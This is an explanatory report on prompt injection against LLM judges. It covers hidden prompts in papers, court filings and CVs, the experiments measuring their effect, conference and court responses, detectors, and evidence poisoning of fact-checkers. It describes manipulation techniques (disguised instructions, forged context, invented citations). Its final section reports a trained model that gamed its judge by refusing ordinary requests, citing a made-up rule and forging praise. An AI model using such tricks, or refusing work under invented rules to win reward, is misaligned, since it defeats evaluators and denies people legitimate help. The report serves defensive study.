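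Lin replies that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author. An author could, for example, hide an instruction to review a completely different paper. But all the prompts he found contained instructions that served the author, which is hard to reconcile with a neutral test.

Lin's reply seems right, and the defence has another problem. A hidden prompt works as a trap only if someone checks what it has caught, and an author who receives a glowing review has little reason to complain about it. Prompts that outline a whole review are even less plausible as traps, because they make an AI review look more like a human one.

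ICML rejects the defence for a different reason. It barred reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, but its organisers compare a hidden prompt to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it.

People who condemn the prompts disagree about what to call them. ICML treats a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if it is meant to get a favourable review. Lin prefers "questionable research practice", a milder category, because he doesn't want to assume malice in authors who may have copied a prompt without much thought. He accepts that institutions may judge a case more severely if they can show that the author meant to deceive and that the deception affected the decision.

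### Whether the early prompts worked

*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of a hidden prompt from one of the preprints. The model did not follow the prompt's instruction to leave out negatives. Its review was positive, but it also rated the paper very highly without the prompt, which left little room for the prompt to improve the verdict.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found the same difficulty in a larger set of 1,000 reviews, which a range of models had written of papers from a 2024 conference. Very simple injections raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any injection. For those models, an injection could turn at most one verdict in 20 from rejection to acceptance. Their leniency is a serious fault in a reviewer, and it also makes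 a high acceptance rate under attack weak evidence that the attack worked.

How a reviewer phrases the request also matters. The hidden prompts did not alter a model's output when Lin explicitly asked it for a negative review or critical comments. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in the Dutch university newspaper Cursor, describes an informal test of one preprint on two chatbots. Perplexity repeated the hidden prompt's praise in its review. ChatGPT recognised the preprint as one others had already flagged and criticised the hidden text, but it became far more enthusiastic when the testers slightly reworded the prompt. Its first response therefore seems to have depended partly on the publicity about that paper.

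### Thirteen models and fifteen manipulations

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, ran a more controlled experiment with 13 models. Eight were open models run locally, and five were commercial models, including GPT-5. The open models reviewed 200 documents: 125 rejected papers, 45 accepted papers and 30 blank conference templates. The commercial models reviewed 50 documents, to save money.

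The researchers assumed an attacker who knows roughly how AI reviewing works but doesn't have the model's weights or exact prompt. They placed each injection in white one-point type at the bottom right of the last page. Software then converted the PDF to plain text, including the hidden words, and passed it to the model with separate trusted instructions. The model scored the paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, such as novelty and technical soundness, and gave a reason for each score. A total above 20 out of 35 counted as an acceptance.

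Sahoo and colleagues adapted 15 known manipulations to peer review and divided them into three classes. The first disguises an instruction with symbols, misspellings or other noise. The second presents a high score as part of a harmless task, such as testing the software that reads the review. These two classes rely on instruction injection and forged context. The third uses persuasion, such as an invented citation or a claim that experts admire the work.

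For each model, the table shows the largest rise in acceptances that any of the 15 manipulations produced. The figures appear to be percentage points, since a value of 2 matches one extra acceptance among 50 papers.

| Model | Largest rise in acceptance | Most effective manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (22B) | 86.3 | Disguised instruction that the model reassembles |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 81.6 | Instruction posed as a logic puzzle |
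| Falcon 3 (10B) | 66.8 | Disguised instruction that the model reassembles |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 47.7 | Disguised instruction that the model reassembles |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 46.9 | Instruction posed as a logic puzzle |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 38.6 | Disguised instruction that the model reassembles |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 37.5 | Misspelled instruction |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 35.4 | Most of the 15, equally |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | Instruction masked with symbols |
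| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0 | Several, equally |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 | Two, equally |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | None |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.0 | None |

Sahoo and colleagues report a "decision flip rate" of 86 percentage points for Mistral Small, but this is the increase in the share of papers accepted, not an attack success rate. The model therefore accepted at most about 14% of the papers before the attack, which left many verdicts that an injection could change to acceptance. The misspelled instruction raised the model's average score by 13.95 points, enough to take a paper from a weak reject to at least a weak accept.

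Average scores can hide changes in verdicts. Sahoo and colleagues describe Qwen 3 as remarkably resilient because no manipulation raised its average score by more than about 2.3 points. Yet the misspelled instruction raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points. A small rise in scores is enough to change many verdicts if many papers score just below the acceptance threshold. For GPT-5 Mini, one manipulation raised the average score by 1.84 points without changing the acceptance rate.

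Most of the hidden texts raised Tulu 3's scores by almost the same amount, about 7.2 points, even though their contents differed. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to a fixed kind of acceptance instead of processing the attack. If so, a harmless hidden sentence might have raised the scores just as much, and the result would be stronger evidence that the judge is fragile than that 15 attacks succeeded.

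The researchers also conclude that social persuasion tends to backfire, which holds for some claims of consensus or authority. When the hidden text claimed that other researchers agreed on the paper's merits, Falcon 3 lowered its score by about 4 points and GPT-5 by about 1. But hidden text that cited supposed evidence raised acceptance by 69 points on Gemma 3 and 61 on Mistral Small.

The five commercial models did much better, but the sample was small. The 13-point rise on Gemini 2.5 Pro corresponds to about six papers. A 2-point rise corresponds to one paper, which ordinary variation between runs could explain. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that Gemini is easier to trap with puzzles because it is good at following complex instructions, and that smaller versions of a model lose some of the reasoning that protects the larger one. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing a handful of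 finished models can't separate these effects from other differences in training.

### Following an instruction and changing a verdict

Commercial chatbots look much more vulnerable in another experiment. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of hidden instruction on ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT followed them in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and the injections could reliably steer a review's tone and recommendation.

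The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. A model can follow a hidden instruction without changing its verdict, so compliance rates will usually be higher than rates of reversed decisions. Torrielli and colleagues also found that instructions near the start of a paper consistently had more influence. Sahoo and colleagues put theirs on the last page, which may partly explain GPT-5's perfect result.

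The setting also differs. Sahoo and colleagues gave their models a detailed rubric and kept it separate from the paper, as a careful operator would. A reviewer in a hurry might upload the PDF with a one-line prompt, which gives the model less guidance to weigh against the hidden text.

### From a steered review to a wrong acceptance

A conference usually collects several reviews of each paper, which dilutes the effect of one bad review. Lin cites an earlier study by Ye and colleagues in which manipulation raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. If one of four reviewers relied on a model whose score an injection had raised by that much, the paper's average score would rise by about 0.66. That wouldn't get a very weak paper accepted, but it could be enough for one near the threshold. The effect grows if several reviewers use chatbots, because the same hidden text reaches every chatbot.

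Hidden text can also make the written report less reliable. *Invisible Text Injection* describes a medical peer review experiment from May 2025 with three commercial models, three ways of prompting them and four versions of a manuscript, each with and without hidden text. The hidden text significantly impaired the models' ability to detect scientific flaws. If the other reviewers miss the same flaw, the editor may never learn of it.

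Sahoo and colleagues designed a vulnerability score that reflects the harm of a wrong acceptance. They assign a severity of 0.90 to a change from reject to accept, 0.40 to a change into or out of the borderline category, and 0.10 to a rise within the same category. They also factor in how human reviewers judged the paper. The exact weights are a matter of choice, but the ordering makes sense because an author gains little from a higher review score that still leads to rejection.

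### What the conferences forbid

The three largest machine-learning conferences now treat an author's hidden prompt as an offence. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* page forbids any attempt at prompt injection. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) strictly prohibits prompt injections and other attempts to manipulate reviewing.

The 2026 rules of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treat an author's hidden request for praise as an attempt to collude with the reviewer. If the reviewer then submits the positive review that the model wrote, ICLR holds both of them accountable, even if they have never communicated. The lazy-reviewer defence therefore fails under these rules, because neither person's offence excuses the other's.

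The conferences differ more on what reviewers may do with LLMs. In 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use them but required them to disclose it, take responsibility for any false statements and protect the paper's confidentiality. The main NeurIPS track forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with unsanctioned LLMs. The separate NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets bans LLMs in reviewing altogether. According to that track's guidelines, the main track is running an experiment with sanctioned LLM support.

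ICML tried two policies at once in 2026. Policy A banned reviewers from using LLMs. Policy B let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but they could not ask an LLM about the paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey had found past reviewers divided. About 40% of the 74 who replied strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy.

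Policy B leaves the verdict to a person but doesn't remove the risk of injection. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a difficult proof still reads an explanation that the paper's author may have influenced. A slanted explanation could make weak work look sound, and the reviewer would then sincerely misjudge it.

Other organisers have made AI reviews part of the official process. According to Lin, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper at its 2026 conference an AI-written review alongside the human ones. These reviews contained no scores, and senior committee members saw them first. Leaving out the score removes an attacker's easiest target, but a slanted critique could still influence its readers.

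### Hidden text as a probe for AI use

Conference organisers can also hide instructions in papers, telling an LLM to leave a recognisable mark in any review it writes. Torrielli and colleagues propose this too, and ICML accepts prompts that are meant only to detect AI use. Lin suggests telling the model to replace some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, which a reader wouldn't notice but software could find.

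ICML used such a probe for its 2026 conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF that told an LLM to include both phrases in its review. The dictionary yields about 14 billion pairs, so a human reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right two by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text.

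The probe flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. ICML also required every submission to have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer. If that person had broken the rule, ICML rejected the submission, whether or not the co-authors knew. It rejected 497 papers for this reason, about 2% of all submissions.

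The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews, but that figure understates how common the practice was. The organisers acted only on reviews under Policy A, while the total includes those under Policy B. The probe also detects only careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and paste the answer with few changes. Some of them must have gone undetected too, because in the organisers' tests most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always.

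These 795 reviews are also the best evidence that hidden text can affect reviews in a real review process. In each case, a model followed an instruction that the reviewer hadn't noticed, and the reviewer submitted the resulting text. An instruction hidden by a paper's author would reach the model the same way. It might succeed less often, since a demand for praise conflicts with writing an honest review. Current models may well resist that demand while following a harmless request to include two phrases.

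NeurIPS also hid prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the prompts contained instructions to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper". People also use such phrases, so one alone would be much weaker evidence of AI use than ICML's random pairs. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying this would make the method less effective.

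The NeurIPS probe led at least one reviewer to wrongly suspect a paper's authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the hidden text when he converted a PDF to a Word document. He assumed that the authors had written it and initially rejected their paper. He reversed this only after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading a discussion of them online. The organisers say they tell reviewers who report the prompts not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who don't report them won't get this advice.

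Auer also objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of others copying reviews from a chatbot. ICML's check is easier to defend because its reviewers had agreed beforehand to the specific rule it tested.

Probes and attacks both rely on chatbots following hidden instructions, so a defence against one tends to disable the other. Software that strips invisible text from a PDF removes the organisers' instruction along with the author's. Organisers can avoid this by screening each submission before adding their own instruction. But they have little control over the reviewer's chatbot, and if developers train chatbots to ignore all hidden instructions, probes like ICML's will stop working.

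## Injected text in evidence: court filings and relevance labels

Someone who hides a prompt in a paper or a CV wants a better verdict on their own work. But many judges also read text they aren't grading. A fact-checking model reads web pages about a claim before deciding whether it is true, and a refund judge may read a courier's record alongside the customer's complaint.

The judge has to rely on this evidence to some extent. A fact-checker that rejected all its sources could never reach a verdict, whereas a judge can grade an essay without accepting any of its claims. The evidence may also be written by someone other than the party being judged. A stranger can publish a page that a fact-checker later retrieves, and a lawyer can pass on a client's document without knowing that it contains hidden text.

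Qu and colleagues' definition of Judgment Integrity also has a gap when the injected text is evidence. The definition requires a judge to ignore any addition that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, but a forged delivery record would change that answer if the reasoner could not tell it was forged. A judge could therefore satisfy the definition and still approve a false claim.

Court filings mix argument with evidence, and both the court and the opposing side read them. In 2026, courts in the United States and Brazil punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in their filings.

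### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who has no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026, he filed a motion for default that contained tiny white text instructing any AI model that read it to agree with the motion and treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as an error.

According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court found the text because two of Elliott's filings had more white space than the others. On 31 July, Judge Walter Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to explain it and warned against hiding anything else. Search Engine Journal reports that Elliott still hid a joke and a link to a SpongeBob video in filings made on the morning of the hearing, 4 August. Spader issued his decision two days later.

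Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings* reports that Judge Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He still sanctioned Elliott because "the wrong lies in the attempt", as quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026).

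Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the other side can't answer an argument it hasn't seen. He also considered a Connecticut rule from June 2026 that requires filers to verify what an AI tool produces. That rule covers unreliable output, such as invented cases, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input to other people's tools. Since no rule specifically covered this conduct, Spader relied on the duty of candour and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

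He let the case continue but withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Filing on paper also defends against white text, which leaves no ink for a scanner to pick up. Elliott told 404 Media that light-grey text could still survive printing and scanning. That may be true, but a person reading the paper copy might see it too.

Elliott described the hidden text as an audit of whether the court was using AI. Some of the researchers who hid prompts in preprints offered a similar defence, and Lin's objection to that defence applies here too, since the text served its author. The text also would not have worked as an audit, because if the court had granted the motion, Elliott could not have known whether a model had obeyed the text or the judge had agreed with the argument.

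404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT ignored the text. The article describes one trial and gives no verdict on the motion without the hidden text for comparison, and ChatGPT mentioned the text only after it was asked about prompt injection.

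Although the court did not use AI, the injected text could still affect other readers who did. Spader's order acknowledged that opposing parties and their lawyers may use AI tools, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, argues that the opposing solicitor is the person most likely to put a filing through AI. If a model summarises a motion for the defendant and leaves out the motion's weaknesses, the defendant's lawyer may not raise them in the reply.

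Smith thinks it is easy to overstate the risk from documents that the parties disclose to each other. People wrote most of these documents before anyone expected a dispute, and had no reason to address a lawyer's software. He is more concerned about documents that people write once they expect to go to court.

### The Parauapebas ruling

Spader found no American decision on the subject, so he cited one from Brazil, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. On 12 May 2026, the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers who had hidden white text in the petition that opened a case. Their client, who had operated tractors and other machines on a farm, was seeking overtime and other payments in a claim worth R$842,500.87.

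The hidden text asked AI systems for a superficial response that left the attached documents unchallenged. The defendant is the one who responds to a petition, so the lawyers seem to have aimed the text mainly at the employer's lawyer. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that the judge, Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Júnior, thought it could have produced either a weak defence or a compromised draft of the court's own judgment.

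Brazil's labour courts use a generative AI system called Galileu to help judges analyse filings and draft rulings. TNOnline reports that, according to the ruling, Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. TARDE's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* adds that the judge made the final decision after a human check.

In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the Mato Grosso bar, instead says the court noticed the anomaly. He doubts that Brazilian court systems generally filter out hidden text, and thinks they rely mainly on human review. The two accounts of the discovery may describe the same events. In a passage of the ruling that Tom's Hardware translates in *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court found the text while processing the petition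 through the system, then changed the font colour to read it.

The judge fined the lawyers R$84,250.08 (about $16,000), which was 10% of the value of the claim. The law allowed up to 20%. He reasoned, as Spader later did, that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the petition, whether or not the text deceived anyone. The text could not have weakened the employer's defence, because the employer never filed one. The worker won part of the claim.

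The judge also had to explain why he was fining the lawyers and not their client. Brazilian procedure normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar, to protect their independence. According to Sagin, the judge held that this protection covers legitimate advocacy but not sabotaging the court's systems. He added that the client had neither the technical knowledge nor the access to draft the petition.

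The bar in Pará suspended both lawyers for 30 days. They deny trying to manipulate the court and say they were protecting their client from AI. That explanation is hard to reconcile with an instruction to leave their own documents unchallenged. One of them also says she was a former partner of the other and had no access to the case file before the ruling. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reports that the lawyers hope to have the fine overturned.

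Brazilian courts have since dealt with at least one more case. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection. The lawyer represented someone accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 in Brasília. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) warns judges in Minas Gerais about hidden prompts and treats their use as a form of bad-faith litigation.

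Neither the Connecticut case nor the one in Parauapebas shows an injection changing a verdict. No model read the filings in Connecticut, and in Parauapebas, Galileu blocked the text before it could influence a draft. Evidence of how such text affects a model that reads it has to come from experiments.

### Injected text and relevance labels

Search engine developers need to know which documents are relevant to which queries. Human assessors used to supply these relevance labels, but LLM judges increasingly do so. The judge reads a query and a passage and decides how relevant the passage is. A system that answers questions from retrieved documents can use the same kind of judgment to choose which passages to use as evidence.

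In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, on queries and passages from the 2022 Deep Learning track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations with labels from human assessors. They injected the passages with text in English, Arabic, Irish, Hebrew, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. In one condition the text was an instruction to the judge, and in another it was a phrase from the query, with no command.

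The table shows the false-positive rate, meaning how often the judge rated a passage as more relevant than the human assessors had.

| Text added to the passage | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Query phrase in English | 27% | 38% |
| Query phrase in one of the other languages | 25–31% | 30–36% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Instruction in one of the other languages | 18–38% | 31–62% |

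The paper's text gives lower clean rates, 19% and 23%, but the difference is small compared with the effect of the instructions. The English instruction also reduced false negatives to 0% on both models, so they almost never rated a passage too low.

These figures include passages that the judge would have overrated without the attack, so they are not attack success rates. Counting only the passages that a judge could overrate gives a rough success rate. GPT-OSS-20B judged 78% of these passages correctly before the attack and 31% afterwards, so the English instruction reversed at least 47/78, or about 60%, of its initially correct verdicts. For Qwen3-32B, the figure is at least 28/74, or about 38%. The English query phrase reversed at least 6% of initially correct verdicts for GPT-OSS-20B and at least 16% for Qwen3-32B.

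Vo and colleagues found that injected query phrases raised the false positive rate in every language on both models. Injected instructions did not always raise it on GPT-OSS-20B, where the rate stayed at 22% in Thai and fell slightly below the clean rate in Irish and Swahili. Their conclusion that injections in other languages consistently increase false positives is therefore too broad. Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable to the Russian instruction than to the English one, so an operator cannot assume that testing in English covers the worst case.

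Query phrases probably work because relevant passages often share words with the query, and a judge that has learned to use shared words as a clue will sometimes give them too much weight. But *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, resisted added queries and keywords but was vulnerable to added sentences, often more so than the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B.

Vo and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, a defence in which an LLM looks for injected content and removes it before judging. It cut the false-positive rate under the English instruction from 69% to 25% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 54% to 30% on Qwen3-32B. But the standard filter did not recognise most query phrases as injections. When the researchers modified it to look for query phrases, it removed nearly all of them, though some reworded queries still got through.

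The researchers' most effective way past the filter was distracting text, which resembled a natural passage but was irrelevant to the query. With this text, Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate reached 35%, compared with 26% on clean passages without a filter. Part of that increase may come from the filter itself, which sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text. The model's rate was at least 27% in every filtered condition, but the study does not report results for filtered passages with nothing injected, so it cannot separate the filter's effect from that of the injected text.

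### Comparing the extracted text with the visible page

PromptArmor looks at what the text says. Input screening can also use what the page looks like. Most AI tools do not look at a PDF as a person would. Software extracts the stored characters and passes them to the model, usually without their colour, size or position, so white text on a white page reaches the model as ordinary words. Screening looks for this difference before the judge reads anything:

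1. Extract all the text from the file, using the same method as the software that feeds the judge.
2. Render each page as an image, which shows what a person would see.
3. Find any extracted text that is missing from the image or too small or faint to read.
4. Remove that text, or flag the document for a person to check.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that work this way for their study of CVs. The first applies simple rules to each piece of text. It flags type smaller than about four points, text with almost no visible ink, and regions where the pixels barely vary. It also measures how far the text colour is from the background:

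d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

Here r, g and b are the red, green and blue values of each colour, from 0 to 255. The detector flags any text with d below 15. White text on a white page has d = 0, so this rule alone would have caught the filings in Connecticut and Parauapebas. The detector also flags pale grey text with all three values at 247, which has d ≈ 13.9. If the three values are 240, d is about 26 and the colour test does not flag the text.

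An LLM then reads the flagged passages and decides whether someone meant to manipulate the screening. This reduces false alarms from watermarks and decorative text, but it adds another LLM judge that reads the attacker's words. An operator can avoid depending on that judge by removing all invisible text before the main judge reads the document.

The second detector gives the page images and the extracted text to a model that can read both, and asks it to find differences. It costs about 134 times as much as the first and takes 18 times as long, and it sometimes reports that visible text is hidden. From samples they checked by hand, the researchers estimated that 86.1% of the first detector's flags and 92.7% of the second's were correct.

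The detectors' miss rate is harder to estimate. Both detectors processed 62,029 CVs, and 61,151 passed both. The researchers inspected 100 of these and found no hidden injections. They take this as a sign that misses are rare, but finding none in a sample of 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That would be more than 1,800 CVs, about twice as many as the detectors flagged.

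Screening can also mean giving the judge only text that a program has read from the page images, so that invisible text never reaches it. Sagin points out that few systems do this, since their developers prefer the text already stored in the file. Reading from images takes longer and introduces errors, particularly in tables and poor scans.

### How common hidden text is in CVs

The overall rate of roughly 1% that Zhang and colleagues reported comes from their cheaper detector. It flagged 993 of the 83,277 CVs in one dataset (1.19%) and 1,037 of the 113,405 in the other (0.91%), or 2,030 in total. The researchers call these rates a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed cases, but some of the flags are also wrong. If 86.1% of them are correct, as in the researchers' manual check, the detector found about 1,750 real cases, or 0.9% of all the CVs.

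Explicit instructions were much rarer, appearing in 9.5% of the flagged CVs in the first dataset and 4.3% in the second. Together, that is about 140 CVs, or roughly one in 1,400 of all those examined.

In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the rate of hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants later became more cautious as employers learned to look for it. The data can't confirm either explanation. In the other dataset, the estimated number of affected CVs kept growing even as the rate fell, because the company received more applications.

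Applicants may have good reason to use false qualifications rather than commands. *ResumeShield* (2026) explains that many screening systems sort a CV into fields, such as skills and education, before scoring them. An invented skill fits one of these fields, but a command may not fit any.

The CV study counted injection attempts, so it does not show how many applicants gained an interview. In an experiment with synthetic CVs, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that an injection could raise a CV's rank when DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4o-mini ranked the applicants. The advantage shrank as more applicants used injections and disappeared when most or all did. At a rate of around 1%, an applicant who injects text will usually have few rivals doing the same.

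Detectors that examine only the words do badly on such CVs. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden injections. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged nearly every CV, so fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. A list of invented skills reads like a list of real ones, so the best sign of an injection is that the applicant hid the text.

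### False statements in plain sight

Screening compares two versions of one document, and this comparison doesn't expose a visible false statement that appears in both, such as skills an applicant invents and lists in ordinary black type, or a false date in a witness statement. Smith reports that even providers with safeguards against injected instructions accept that no system can certify a document as completely free of them, and a false statement need not contain an instruction at all.

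Research on automated fact-checking deals with this problem directly. These systems retrieve documents about a claim and decide whether the documents support it. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that most studies assume honest sources, although corrupted evidence affects the verdict.

*GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checkers, isolates the effect of false evidence by keeping the claim and its correct label fixed and changing only the documents that the system receives. A ratio α sets the share of malicious documents, so at α = 0 the system gets only the original evidence. In one type of attack, the researchers choose a verdict opposite to the correct one, such as "mostly false" for a mostly true claim, and write documents that support it and look like credible sources. Because the claim never changes, a difference in the verdict as α rises must come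 from the evidence or from random variation between runs.

*Fact2Fiction* (2025) attacks fact-checking systems that investigate a claim in several steps. These systems often publish a justification with each verdict to explain it to readers. The attacker uses the justification to decide what false evidence to write and which parts of the argument to concentrate on. The attack succeeded significantly more often than earlier methods. Adding more false documents eventually stopped helping, at a point that depended on both the attack and the design of the fact-checker.

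A judge can reason sensibly and still be wrong. Suppose it starts with even odds that a claim is true and assumes that each page it reads is independently right 80% of the time. Each page then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the direction it supports. Three honest pages contradict the claim, which makes the odds 64 to 1 against it. An attacker then publishes five pages supporting the claim, which multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 in its favour. The judge ends up with odds of 16 to 1 in favour, so it gives a false claim a probability of about 94%.

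The attack works without a hidden word or a command in any of the five pages because the fact-checker wrongly treats them as independent. If reliable information about who published each page showed that one person wrote all five, the fact-checker could count them as a single page, and the probability would fall to about 6%. The attacker is unlikely to include that information in the text.

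## A model in training that learned to deceive its judge

In the cases so far, someone set out to influence a judge. Text that misleads a judge can also appear without anyone intending it, because training a model on the judge's verdicts can reward such text.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Yale, describes a small model that learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and praise its own refusal. Two much stronger judges gave it high marks.

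### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same request (eight in this study).
2. The judge gives each answer a score, which serves as the reward.
3. Software compares each score with the average for that request.
4. The software adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

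This is a form of reinforcement learning known as GRPO. The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover all eight answers. The calculation uses only the scores, so it treats a good answer and a misleading one alike if the judge scores them the same. The word "deceived" describes the policy's effect on the judge and does not imply that the policy intended it.

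Essays have no answer key, so the researchers needed another way to tell whether a rising reward reflected better answers. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference judge. It scored about 164,000 sample answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards, while the reference judge only scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate test requests. If the reward rises while the reference score falls, the policy is reward hacking, meaning it raises its reward without doing the task better.

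Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. The others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers trained policies from three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps.

### Two kinds of judge, two outcomes

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum reward of 9, but their reference scores fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Penalising the policy for drifting from the original model did not help, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each request.

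With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reward also approached the maximum, but this time the reference score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the scores alone, these judges appeared to produce better models.

The researchers then read the answers. One request was for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy refused, saying the platform did not allow it to write text. It then wrote a marker for the end of its response, followed by what appeared to be an assessor's note confirming that the refusal was correct and clearly explained. Next, it invented a platform policy that prohibited exactly this request and added more praise for the refusal. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected.

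The answer combines forged context with persuasion. In its written reasoning, the reference judge took the invented policy as real, concluded that a refusal was the right response, noted that "There's no adversarial content" and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The strategy probably spread because it fits any request. Once a judge accepts that a request is forbidden, a short refusal deserves full marks, so the model in training never has to write a good essay. None of the scores revealed the problem, but anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed it.

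The judges' accuracy on a fixed test did not predict these results. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The 14B non-reasoning judge reached 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9, yet the reference score fell sharply when the model trained against the first and rose sharply when it trained against the second.

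### The deception worked on another judge

The researchers next entered the Llama policy in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, which used a judge that scored each answer on its own. The policy still scored 89.6% on the 250 creative-writing requests, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash. It outscored Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%), both leading models in 2025. On 500 harder requests, many about software or mathematics, it scored 39.1% against a stronger baseline, o3-mini.

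A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise judge, did even better. Each of its answers earned a reward equal to the share of other answers to the same request that it beat. After an adjustment for style, the policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. Without the adjustment, the scores were 99.2% and 97.2%.

This policy's answers look much like hand-written prompt injections. They contain many false markers for the end of the text or file. They also restate the user's request with added requirements that the policy's answer meets and that the rival answer, written without them, probably does not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and to penalise the rival for missing them. The constant answer that topped chatbot leaderboards in 2024 also worked by rewriting the comparison, but researchers designed that answer.

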